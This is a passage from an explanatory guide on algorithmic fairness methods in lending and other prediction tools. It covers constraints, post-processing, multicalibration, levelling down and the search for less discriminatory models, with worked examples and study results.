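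The tolerance set in the software may not limit the same gap as the supplier's promise. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate. In the lending example, group B's rate differs from the overall rate by 60% of the gap between the groups, so a tolerance of 5 points would allow a gap of 8.3 points between them. The developer would have to set the tolerance to 3 points to keep that gap within 5.

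The size of the test set also limits how small a tolerance is worth promising. With 600 repayers from group A and 400 from group B in the test data, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, so a measured gap of 2 points could really be 8. Halving the margin takes four times as many repayers.

If the disparity between groups is already small, a fairness constraint may do more harm than good. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that adjusting a finished model's outputs increased the disparity in three of the four cases where it started below 5 points. Four cases is a tiny sample, and these methods differ from those used in training, but random variation can distort the results of any method when there is little disparity to correct.

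### Using the tool without group data

Reweighing, the reductions method and adversarial training all need group data during training, but not once the tool is in use. How well the fairness constraint works without group data at that stage depends on the other inputs. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, because every method in their experiments had access to the protected characteristic when making predictions.

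If the tool in the lending example received only the three scores, it could try to help group B by also recommending everyone with a score of 40%. The true positive rates would rise to 93% in group A and 70% in group B, but the gap would widen from 20 points to 23. To recommend more repayers from group B without also recommending similar people from group A, the tool would need inputs that act as proxies for group membership.

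Wilms and Heitz examined a constrained model that predicted income without access to the protected characteristic. It reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 points by, in effect, applying a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other. They present this as a single observation, but it can happen with other models because leaving group membership out of the inputs does not guarantee that both groups face the same standard. A developer who has to defend the tool in court should therefore check what standard it applies to each group.

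### What the toolkits offer

Developers rarely have to program these methods themselves. Agarwal and colleagues published their code as part of Fairlearn, a free Python package. Fairlearn's user guide now covers methods for data preparation, reductions, adversarial training and adjustments after training. Version 0.13.0 added a data preparation method that learns a new representation of the inputs. The latest version, 0.14.0, came out in June 2026, according to its listing on piwheels.

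The other main toolkit, AI Fairness 360, offers more methods. Its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *AI Fairness 360*, lists reweighing, adversarial debiasing, both versions of the reductions method and a method for protecting many overlapping subgroups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) provides standard fact sheets for 16 of this toolkit's methods and four of Fairlearn's, which makes it easier to compare what each method needs and which criterion it targets.

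### How the methods compare

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) made the widest recent comparison in *Bias Begins with Data*. They collected 44 datasets and defined 136 test cases, each pairing a dataset with one or more protected characteristics. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary model five times on each case, producing 5,440 models. The fairness methods included adversarial training and the grid search version of reductions, but not reweighing.

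No method was consistently best. Grid search and adversarial training tended to rank well, but their rankings varied widely between cases, and adversarial training often made models fairer but much less accurate. A large share of the results were within one percentage point of the ordinary model's. One data preparation method sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

Simson and colleagues also looked for features of the data that predicted how well each method would work. How easily one could predict the protected characteristic from the other inputs was an influential factor in how much each method changed equalised odds. This fits the lending example, where the tool could not help group B without proxies. Nearly 60% of the datasets came from the United States, and the researchers describe their experiments as illustrative. The results are still a strong reason to try several methods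 on the bank's own data, since a method's good ranking on other datasets predicts little about how well it will work there.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests fairness methods on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, with noise added to protect privacy. In the EU, Article 4a favours such data over real sensitive data. Adjusting a finished model gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than changing the training data in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, although the average difference was small. Constraints applied during data preparation or training were more fragile because the synthetic records differed from the real population.

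### Constraints that fail on new data

A model can meet a fairness constraint on its training data but violate it on new cases. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending. It was most severe when there were few training records. Some fairness methods made it worse than ordinary training did, in certain cases doubling the difference between the unfairness measured on the training data and on the test data.

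Their mathematical analysis identifies two causes. One is a model that depends too closely on the particular records in its training data. The other is small or unequal groups, which enter their limit on the error for demographic parity through the sum

1/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + 2) + 1/(*n*<sub>B</sub> + 2)

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of records from each group. With 1,000 records from each, the sum is about 0.002. With 1,900 from one group and 100 from the other, it is about 0.010, although the total is the same. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as repayers in group B. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) likewise concludes that a measured gap is reliable only if the model has not adapted too closely to its sample and no group is too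 small.

Neural networks learn from one small batch of records at a time. Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every batch from each of two groups. The table shows the demographic parity gap between men and women on new COMPAS records.

| Fairness method | Training records | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP, which penalises the gap directly | 250 | 5.6 points | 4.2 points |
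| DiffDP | 2,500 | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence on the group | 250 | 10.1 points | 5.9 points |
| HSIC | 2,500 | 9.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Prejudice Remover, which penalises information about the group | 250 | 12.8 points | 10.6 points |
| Prejudice Remover | 2,500 | 13.6 points | 12.6 points |

Balancing helped two of the methods a lot when there were enough records, but it barely helped the third. It adds almost no work, so developers who train neural networks should try it. They should also train with a stricter tolerance than the one they promise, and measure the final gap on records that were not used to train or choose the model.

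### Constraints that conflict between groups

Narrowing the gap for one characteristic can open a gap for another. Suppose groups A and B each contain equal numbers of creditworthy men and women. The tool recommends 80% of the creditworthy people in group A and 60% in group B, with no difference between the sexes. The easiest way to meet a constraint on the gap between the groups during training might be to raise the rate for men in group B to 90% and leave the other rates unchanged.

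Group B's overall rate would then be 75%, within 5 points of group A's. But across groups, the rate for men would rise from 70% to 85%, while the rate for women would stay at 70%. Women in group B would still have a rate of 60%, so they would gain nothing from a constraint meant to help their group.

The developer can add constraints for sex and for each combination of group and sex. Agarwal and colleagues did this for demographic parity and equalised odds with four groups defined by sex and race. But each added subgroup is smaller, so its rate is less certain. If half of group B's 400 repayers are women, the margin of error on the women's rate is about 7 points. The developer should avoid combining fairness criteria that contradict each other, because this makes the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove meaningless.

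### When the user sees the score

Most of these constraints apply to the recommendation, but a loan officer may also see a score. Suppose the constrained tool recommends the 200 additional people from group B who bring the gap down to 5 points. Each has a 40% or 20% chance of repaying. If the screen shows that chance beside the word "recommended", the officer may well reject everyone below 70%. The true positive rates would then return to 80% and 60%, even though the tool's recommendations would still pass the fairness test.

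Showing the constrained model's own output instead can mislead the officer. After reweighing, an applicant from group B with a 40% chance of repaying would score 50%. With a mixture of models, an output of 50% may mean that half of the models recommend the applicant, not that the applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. The reductions method cannot correct this with a calibration constraint, because it handles only constraints that compare people within fixed categories, such as repayers in group B, while calibration compares people according to the model's own output.

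Adversarial training can constrain the score directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that fully meeting equalised odds conflicts with calibration. The supplier therefore has to decide what the officer will see before choosing a constraint, and then test whether that output meets the fairness criterion. If officers see calibrated scores and apply their own cut-offs, the supplier can promise equal opportunity only at the cut-offs it has tested.

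## Adjusting scores and thresholds after training

A bank that buys a finished tool usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the cut-offs or correct the scores. Researchers call this post-processing. The bank needs past scores, repayment outcomes and, for most methods, each person's group, but it does not need access to the model's internals.

### Choosing a threshold for each group

The standard method, from Hardt and colleagues, starts with a ROC curve for each group. The curve shows the true positive rate and the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The more accurate the scores are for a group, the more repayers the bank can recommend at a given false positive rate.

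To achieve equal opportunity, the bank takes three steps:

1. Pick a target true positive rate, such as 80%.
2. Find the threshold on each group's curve that gives this rate.
3. Add up the cost of the resulting mistakes, then try other targets and keep the cheapest.

After adjustment, the tool needs only an applicant's score and group. Setting different thresholds for different groups is almost certainly unlawful in US lending, so the method is mainly useful there for estimating the cost of meeting a fairness criterion.

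In the lending example, group A already has a true positive rate of 80%, so the bank could keep group A's threshold and lower group B's. With the tool's three scores, the bank would have to recommend 300 more people to reach 80 more repayers. Suppose instead that finer scores let the bank find those 80 repayers among 170 people, and that loan officers follow every recommendation.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
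|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended applicants who would repay | 480 | 240 | 320 |
| Recommended applicants who would default | 120 | 60 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 68% |

Group B's selection rate is still only 78% of group A's. The 80 creditworthy people in group B who now get loans clearly benefit. Another 90 people in group B now get loans and default, which can leave them with fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Nobody in group A loses a recommendation, but people in group A with the same scores as these 170 people still do not get one.

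The bank would also earn less. If it breaks even on applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, each default costs it as much as two and a third repaid loans earn. Its profit would fall by 43%, from the earnings on 300 repaid loans to the earnings on 170, and it might recover some of this by charging all borrowers more.

Hardt and colleagues found a smaller loss when they applied the method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with thresholds for four racial groups. The table compares each rule with the most profitable set of group thresholds.

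| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The percentages are based on defaults on any of a person's accounts, which are much more common than defaults on one new loan, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

### Randomising for equalised odds

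Equalised odds requires both rates to match, so the two groups must be at the same point on the graph. Their curves may meet only where the tool recommends nobody or everybody. The bank can reach other points by using two thresholds for a group and recommending a random share of the people who score between them.

The bank can also randomise the tool's original recommendations. It would withdraw one in six of group A's recommendations at random, and recommend a random one in six of the people it had turned away in group B. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 25%, the best pair of rates for the bank that both can reach this way.

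| Recommended applicants | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 480 | 400 | 240 | 267 |
| Would default | 120 | 100 | 60 | 150 |

Eighty creditworthy people in group A lose a recommendation so that 27 in group B can gain one, and the number of defaulters rises from 180 to 250. The bank would also have to tell some applicants that it rejected them by lottery. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds means classifying everyone as poorly as the group hardest to predict. In their credit data, equalised odds made it slightly harder for creditworthy people of every race to get a loan. Equal opportunity avoids the lottery when scores are fine-grained enough, which is another reason to prefer it for lending.

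### How well post-processing works

Evidence suggests that adjusting a finished model compares fairly well with building fairness into training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covers more than 11,000 models and 11 prediction tasks. In every task, adjusting the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that fairness constraints during training can give higher accuracy but usually cannot reduce disparities as far. It also found that calibrating the scores before adjusting them led to fairer results.

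These comparisons assume that whoever adjusts the model has reliable outcomes and group data. A buyer also needs records that the vendor did not use for training. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a test on health survey data in which choosing thresholds on the training records widened the gap in selection rates between racial groups from 9 to 25 percentage points, while choosing them on separate records narrowed it to 4. The model had almost memorised its training records, so its scores on them were a poor guide to how it would score new people.

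### Repairing scores across overlapping groups

A buyer can correct the scores instead of moving thresholds. Suppose 400 applicants each score 40%, and 40% of them repay. The scores look calibrated, but some groups within the 400 repay at higher rates than others.

| | Employed | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 100 repay | 20 of 100 repay |
| Group B | 60 of 100 repay | 40 of 100 repay |

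*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that recalibrating each group separately fails once groups overlap. For example, group B as a whole repays 50% of the time, so its scores seem too low, while self-employed people repay 30% of the time, so theirs seem too high. But a self-employed person in group B has a score of 40%, which is already right.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a solution called multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping ones. For every sufficiently large group *S* in the collection and almost every score *v* that its members receive,

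| (average true chance of repayment among members of *S* with score *v*) − *v* | ≤ *α*

where *α* is the tolerated error. Their algorithm looks for a group and a score that break this rule, corrects those people's scores, and starts looking again. In the example, it could first raise group B to 50% and lower group A to 30%. It would then find that employed people with a score of 50% really repay 60% of the time, and self-employed people with that score 40% of the time. After similar corrections in group A, all four scores are right.

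Each correction brings the scores closer to the true rates, so the process eventually stops, with almost no loss of accuracy. The collection can include any group that a simple rule on the inputs can identify, such as self-employed people under 30 with no missed payments. Multicalibration can provide the finer scores that the bank needed to find 80 more repayers. Because it can do this without using a protected characteristic, it is also easier to defend legally than group thresholds.

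Multicalibration does not equalise true positive rates, and it reproduces any bias in the recorded outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider it better than equal error rates for some purposes, such as predicting Tay-Sachs disease. The disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so equalising error rates could understate a real risk.

The method also needs a lot of data. The number of records needed to guarantee success grows slowly with the number of groups, but rises about 45-fold when *α* is halved. Searching a very large collection of groups can take too long. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a version for very large datasets that finds the groups without the user having to list them. When group labels are missing, a developer can use estimated labels. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) proves that correcting scores for these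 estimated groups lowers the upper limit on the error for the real groups.

### Six methods at an Ontario college

Such methods can go wrong when a buyer applies them, as the Ontario study shows. McConvey and colleagues trained their replica of the college's prediction model on about half of the 168,550 student records, used a quarter to calibrate it and configure the six methods, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138 students.

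A positive prediction here is a prediction that the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who gets no help, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time.

| Method | Predicted to succeed (domestic, international) | Struggling students missed (domestic, international) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 75.6%, 91.6% | 43.8%, 56.3% |
| GetFair: one new threshold for everyone | 79.4%, 91.6% | 49.9%, 56.4% |
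| Decoupled classifiers: rescales each group's scores | 75.6%, 91.6% | 43.8%, 56.3% |
| Reject option: changes borderline predictions by group | 71.3%, 92.1% | 38.4%, 58.2% |
| Modification with bias scores: flips predictions that seem tied to group membership | 75.6%, 91.2% | 43.8%, 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation: uses a substitute model to ask how a prediction would change with the student's group | 75.6%, 95.6% | 43.8%, 77.3% |
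| Group-balanced conformal prediction: sets group thresholds to reach a shared rate | 47.0%, 43.6% | 16.4%, 8.7% |

The reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap in predicted success because they assumed that the smaller group, international students, was disadvantaged. For age and gender, the smallest group actually had the lowest rate, so the same assumption did not widen the gap.

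When the researchers corrected this assumption, the reject option narrowed the gap from 16 points to about 9. It missed fewer struggling international students (46%) but more struggling domestic students (50%). Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because the adapted method could correct predictions only for a numerical minority.

Calling international students "advantaged" is questionable. The tool predicted success for them at a higher rate, but a student who needs help is better off with a prediction of failure. When bias mitigation "favoured" international students, the tool missed 77% of those who were struggling, up from 56%. A college that first asked whom each mistake harms would compare the share of struggling students missed in each group, and by that measure international students were worse off even before mitigation.

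The results for gender show a similar problem. Modification with bias scores cut the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 3.5 points to 0.3, which almost satisfies equal opportunity. But the share of struggling students who were missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the fairness measure improves while the students' situation does not.

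Among students under 25, GetFair wrongly flagged fewer successful students but missed 49% of struggling students, up from 43%. Predictions were consistently poor for students whose gender was unknown or not recorded as male or female. The unadjusted model recognised 67% of successful students in this group, compared with 97% of successful women and 93% of successful men. The test data included only 42 students from this group, so the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 88%, and no method clearly helped them.

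Group-balanced conformal prediction came closest to equal rates and missed the fewest struggling students, but it also flagged half of the international students who would have succeeded. This was largely because the researchers set the shared rate at 50%. A rate of 80% would have flagged about one student in five, which the advisers could have handled. The researchers had also adapted several published methods to work without access to the model. The study is therefore better evidence that small configuration choices can make a fairness method fail than that post-processing cannot work.

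### Levelling down

The lottery for equalised odds took loans from 80 creditworthy people in group A and gave them to only 27 in group B. In philosophy, the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism is a familiar argument that equality has no value if the only way to achieve it is to make the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply it to fairness methods in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

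In one hypothetical example, a tool misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among White patients. The developer can relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by relabelling some White patients as low risk, but the tool then misses more cancers among White patients and no Black patient benefits.

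Equalizing rates between groups can lower one group's rate because criteria such as equal opportunity require equal rates without specifying how high they should be. Software usually looks for the most accurate way to make the rates equal, and changes to borderline cases in both groups reduce accuracy least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example with a slightly more flexible model, every constraint they tried raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. Developers often report only the gap between the groups, which hides the drop in one group's rate.

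On data from the US lender Lending Club, a model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, using a separate threshold for each income group made the rates almost equal by predicting default for about 40% of every group. The original model had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from a change in how the software weighed the two kinds of error, not from the fairness constraint.

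Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts to reduce differences between the people an advertiser could reach and those who saw the advert. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports tests with real adverts in which the system improved on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs. As a result, fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

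The objection is strong for cancer screening, where missing a White patient's cancer does not help a Black patient. It is much weaker when supply is limited, as when the bank can make only 900 loans. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down in such cases, for example when a college cannot afford to fund women's sports as generously as it has funded men's.

Their main remedy is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a free toolkit that can, for example, require a true positive rate of at least 70% in each group. The toolkit can also forbid changes that lower a group's selection rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a baseline for each group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) instead divides people among several models so that no group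 would do better with a single shared model or with another group's model.

Raising the worse-off group's rate to match the other group's usually reduces accuracy more than moving both rates to a value in between, because it requires changing predictions made with higher confidence. A tool can meet a minimum true positive rate simply by recommending everyone, so the bank should set a minimum precision as well. With minimums of 80% for the true positive rate and 65% for precision, the adjusted tool passes in both groups. With only the original three scores, group B's precision would fall to 53%, so the bank would need better information about those applicants, or a better model, to meet both minimums.

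## Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities

Developers can look for a better model among those they could have trained but did not. Model multiplicity means that many models have about equal accuracy but treat individuals or groups differently. In the lending example, another model might recommend the same numbers of repayers and defaulters as the current tool but choose different people.

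| | Current tool (A, B) | Alternative (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended applicants who would repay | 480, 240 | 450, 270 |
| Recommended applicants who would default | 120, 60 | 110, 70 |
| Selection rate | 60%, 30% | 56%, 34% |
| True positive rate | 80%, 60% | 75%, 67.5% |
| Precision | 80%, 80% | 80%, 79% |

Both models recommend 900 people, of whom 720 would repay, and both classify 77% of applicants correctly. The bank would earn the same from either. The alternative reduces the gap in true positive rates from 20 points to 7.5, but it recommends 30 fewer creditworthy applicants from group A.

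Such alternatives exist because a training algorithm usually minimises the total number of errors, regardless of whom they affect. If two models make equally many errors, the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) or the sample of records used for training can determine which one the developer gets. Changing the inputs or the model family can make a bigger difference, because the new model may identify borrowers who would repay but whom the old one missed.

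### How to run the search

A basic search has five steps:

1. Set an accuracy floor before looking at any disparities.
2. Train candidates with different seeds, training samples, inputs or model families.
3. On records kept out of training, discard candidates below the floor and measure the disparity of the rest.
4. Choose the candidate with the smallest disparity.
5. Measure its accuracy and disparity again on fresh records that played no part in the choice.

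The floor should reflect what the bank needs. A model that recommends lending to 750 applicants who would repay and 210 who would default also classifies 77% of applicants correctly. But if each default costs as much as two and a third repaid loans earn, the bank's profit would be 13% lower with this model.

The last step matters because the smallest measured disparity is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 candidate models all have a true gap of 20 points, and the bank tests each on a different sample of 600 repayers from group A and 400 from group B. The smallest measured gap would average about 13 points. Testing all the models on the same records reduces this effect, because their measurement errors then tend to go in the same direction, but does not remove it.

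In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested this kind of search with 100 candidate models at a time. On US income data, the chosen model's gap in selection rates on fresh records was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. The chosen model was slightly more useful, measured by its true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, when the candidates were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and slightly less useful when they were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the researchers could not distinguish any reduction from chance.

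The search often missed the best candidate. On the income data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new records 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the model family and how the researchers varied it. On the German data, the chosen model had the smallest gap less than 2% of the time. An honest developer will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues suggest punishing firms for this may be a mistake.

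### Searching across model families

Retraining models from one family many times can miss larger differences between families. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose comparing model families first, which takes few resources and little technical expertise. They trained five families on US mortgage applications from 2021. A positive prediction in their data is a denial, so the rates describe how well each model reproduces lenders' past denials. The table shows the gaps between White and Black applicants.

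| Model family | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 points | 18 points |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies the most similar past cases | 5 points | 19 points |
| Single decision tree | 11 points | 14 points |
| Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated | 14 points | 18 points |
| Random forest | 24 points | 3 points |

The random forest is worst on one criterion and best on the other, so the bank has to choose a criterion before comparing model families. The random forest was also the most accurate, with a median accuracy above 67%, and naive Bayes was the least accurate, so the five models are not all equally good alternatives. However, logistic regression and nearest neighbours combined fairly high accuracy with small gaps in true positive rates.

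The data contain no repayment outcomes, so Samad and colleagues assume that every approved loan was repaid and that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. The test therefore treats past lenders' mistakes as correct decisions. The study is good evidence that the choice of family can change disparities a lot, but weak evidence about which family a lender should use.

### When to stop

A developer can always train one more model, and some lenders' advisers have objected that a duty to search would have no end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem. If training one more model costs *c* and reducing the gap by one point is worth *b*, the developer should stop when

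expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ *c*/*b*

Suppose retraining produces gaps spread evenly between 10 and 20 points. After *t* models, the smallest gap is 10 + 10/(*t* + 1) points on average, which is 11 after nine models and 10.9 after ten. If each model costs the bank $500 to train and check, and a one-point reduction is worth $10,000, the bank should stop when the expected reduction from one more model falls below 0.05 points. By this formula, that happens after 13 models.

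In practice, the bank does not know how the gaps are spread, so it cannot calculate the expected reduction. Hays and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on it, by multiplying limits on two quantities. The first is the chance that the next model beats the best so far. With confidence 1 − *δ*, after two or more models this chance is at most

1 − [(*t* − 1)/*δ* + 1]<sup>−1/(*t* − 1)</sup>

The second is the average improvement when the next model has a smaller gap than any so far. Without further assumptions, this average can be no larger than the smallest gap so far, since the next model might have no gap at all. If the developer knows that no model can have a gap below some minimum, the average can be no larger than the difference between the smallest gap so far and that minimum.

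The table applies these limits to the evenly spread gaps, with 95% confidence and the average smallest gap at each stage.

| Models trained | Smallest gap | Expected reduction from one more | Upper limit if the 10-point minimum is known | Upper limit with no assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 11.0 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 5.2 |
| 19 | 10.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 59 | 10.2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

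The chance limit holds for all the checks together, so the bank can check the result after each model and stop as soon as it is low enough. To show that another model is worth less than 0.05 points, the bank would need about 35 models if it knew the 10-point minimum and about 2,100 if it assumed nothing.

Hays and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. One is the US income data, which they used as a stand-in for lending decisions. They used the other two to predict employment in Alabama and mortgage lending in New York. For each dataset, they trained thousands of models and compared selection rates for White and non-White people. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and gradient boosted trees (small decision trees added one after another).

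The largest and smallest disparities among thousands of models often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. However, the standard deviation of the disparity was only 1 to 5 points, so a typical retrained model's disparity was much closer to the average than these extremes were.

After about 60 models at most, an additional model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases, the reductions became extremely small after fewer than 10 models. A developer who followed the upper limit would generally have continued for tens of models too long, and the limit performed worse on the mortgage data and with logistic regression.

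Training too many models may not matter much when the models are small. The researchers estimated a computing cost of $0.00004 per model, so 2,100 would cost about eight cents. But their datasets had only 3,000 records each, and commercial lenders may use millions. More data would make training more expensive but would probably also make retrained models more alike, so 60 is not a general rule.

A very small measured gap is usually partly luck, and the model's true gap is larger. The guarantee also assumes that this difference does not shrink as the search finds smaller measured gaps. In the experiments, the true expected gain should have exceeded the limit in at most 5% of searches, but on the employment data it did so in 16% to 38% of searches with ordinary models. Hays and colleagues attribute this to their simulation, which drew from a fixed pool of models, and expect the assumption to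 hold in real use. Until someone tests that, the certificate is useful evidence of a serious search but does not prove that the search was sufficient.

It also covers only the training procedure the developer chose. A bank that has tried enough random seeds still doesn't know whether other inputs or another model family would give an equally accurate model with smaller disparities.

### What counts as a better model

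When a rejected applicant proposes a less discriminatory alternative in court, the court can't evaluate it just by comparing its accuracy and disparity figures with those of the bank's model. Laufer and colleagues show why with a rule that recommends everyone in the bank's old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since. This rule is useless for lending, but it is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants.

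No simple numerical test excludes all such rules, because a complex model can also memorise its records. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to consider how complex the model is and how much data supports it. For models from the same family, comparing measurements on representative data is usually enough.

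The date of the data matters too. Suppose two models looked equally good before release and the bank picked one arbitrarily. An applicant might later use another year of records to show that the other model had a smaller gap. This would be a good reason to switch models, but poor evidence that the bank chose badly, since it could not have known this when it chose.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, even for a firm that knows the whole population, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But they give an efficient method, which also assumes full knowledge of the population, for getting as close to the best model as the firm likes. A firm can therefore reasonably cite the difficulty as an excuse for missing a tiny improvement, but not for refusing to search.

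### When fairness costs accuracy

Developers often assume that a smaller disparity must mean worse predictions. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is unavoidable for selection rates. Let group A have the higher base rate, and let *λ* be the weight on false positives. An equally useful model with no disparity is mathematically possible if, and only if,

TPR − *λ* FPR ≤ 1 − min(*n*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>+</sub>, *λn*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>−</sub>) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

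where TPR and FPR cover all applicants together, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes, and *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers who would repay and default. In the lending example with *λ* = 1, the left side is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 and the right side is 0.80. So different base rates alone do not force the bank to choose between usefulness and equal selection rates.

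This does not mean that the bank can build such a model, because the calculation allows rules that use the true outcomes. A more realistic limit is the Pareto frontier for the tool's actual inputs, the set of rules whose disparity nobody can reduce without losing accuracy. For equal opportunity, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, describe the frontier with a threshold for each group:

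Group A: 1/(2 − *λ*/*π*<sub>A</sub>)

Group B: 1/(2 + *λ*/*π*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *π* is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay, and *λ* now controls how strongly the rule favours a smaller gap. In the lending example, *π* is 0.3 for group A and 0.2 for group B. With *λ* = 0, both thresholds are 50%, which gives the highest accuracy. With *λ* = 0.1, the threshold is 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

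Suppose the tool's three scores of 80%, 40% and 20% contain everything the inputs reveal about repayment. The bank then faces a real trade-off:

| Gap in true positive rates | Cheapest change in accuracy terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | None | 77% |
| 10 points | Recommend 100 more people in group B with scores of 40% | 76% |
| 0 points | Also stop recommending 75 people in group A with scores of 80% | 73.75% |

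The last step is levelling down, since it denies loans to those 75 people, 60 of whom would repay. Levelling down lowers accuracy the least here because rejecting someone who would repay reduces accuracy no more than approving someone who would default. US lenders can hardly use separate thresholds for different groups, so the frontier is mainly a benchmark for judging other models.

The alternative model with the 7.5-point gap cannot exist under these conditions. It would be possible only if the current tool left some of the information in its inputs unused, or if the bank added better inputs. Finding an equally accurate model with a much smaller gap therefore suggests that the original was not on the frontier.

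Existing methods often fall short of the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The constrained income model that Wilms and Heitz examined fell short even at its most accurate setting, where the best rule applies the same threshold to both groups and no accuracy is given up for fairness. The model gave favourable predictions to some people below the 50% threshold and unfavourable ones to some above it.

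Sharma and colleagues compared several methods, including the reductions method, with their estimated frontier on simulated data, images and the income data. Many of the methods made more errors than necessary even with no fairness requirement. For the income data, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the frontier is an estimate that a better model could move. Both studies suggest that developers should first compare their most accurate model with the frontier, since any shortfall in that model's accuracy is not caused by a fairness requirement.

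RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009, shows how much a poor starting model can matter. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program that labelled 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as the tool's training data contained. They then trained a simple points-based model and tested it on people released in 2019.

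| Measure | RisCanvi | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates for reoffenders and others | 55.3% | 70.0% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 17.0% |
| Others wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 43.0% |
| Largest gap between groups in reoffenders missed | 15.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Largest gap between groups in others wrongly flagged | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

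The new model is much better at distinguishing people who would reoffend from those who would not, and its errors fall more evenly on groups defined by age, sex and nationality, even though it was trained without any fairness constraint. But it also flags eight times as many people who would not reoffend, and they could be denied parole as a result. Whether the new model is an improvement depends on the weight given to each type of error, and balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally.

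The same model's gap in wrongful flags was 30 points on the training records, which included a higher proportion of reoffenders. A developer who looked only at those records would have greatly overestimated the disparity among people released later.

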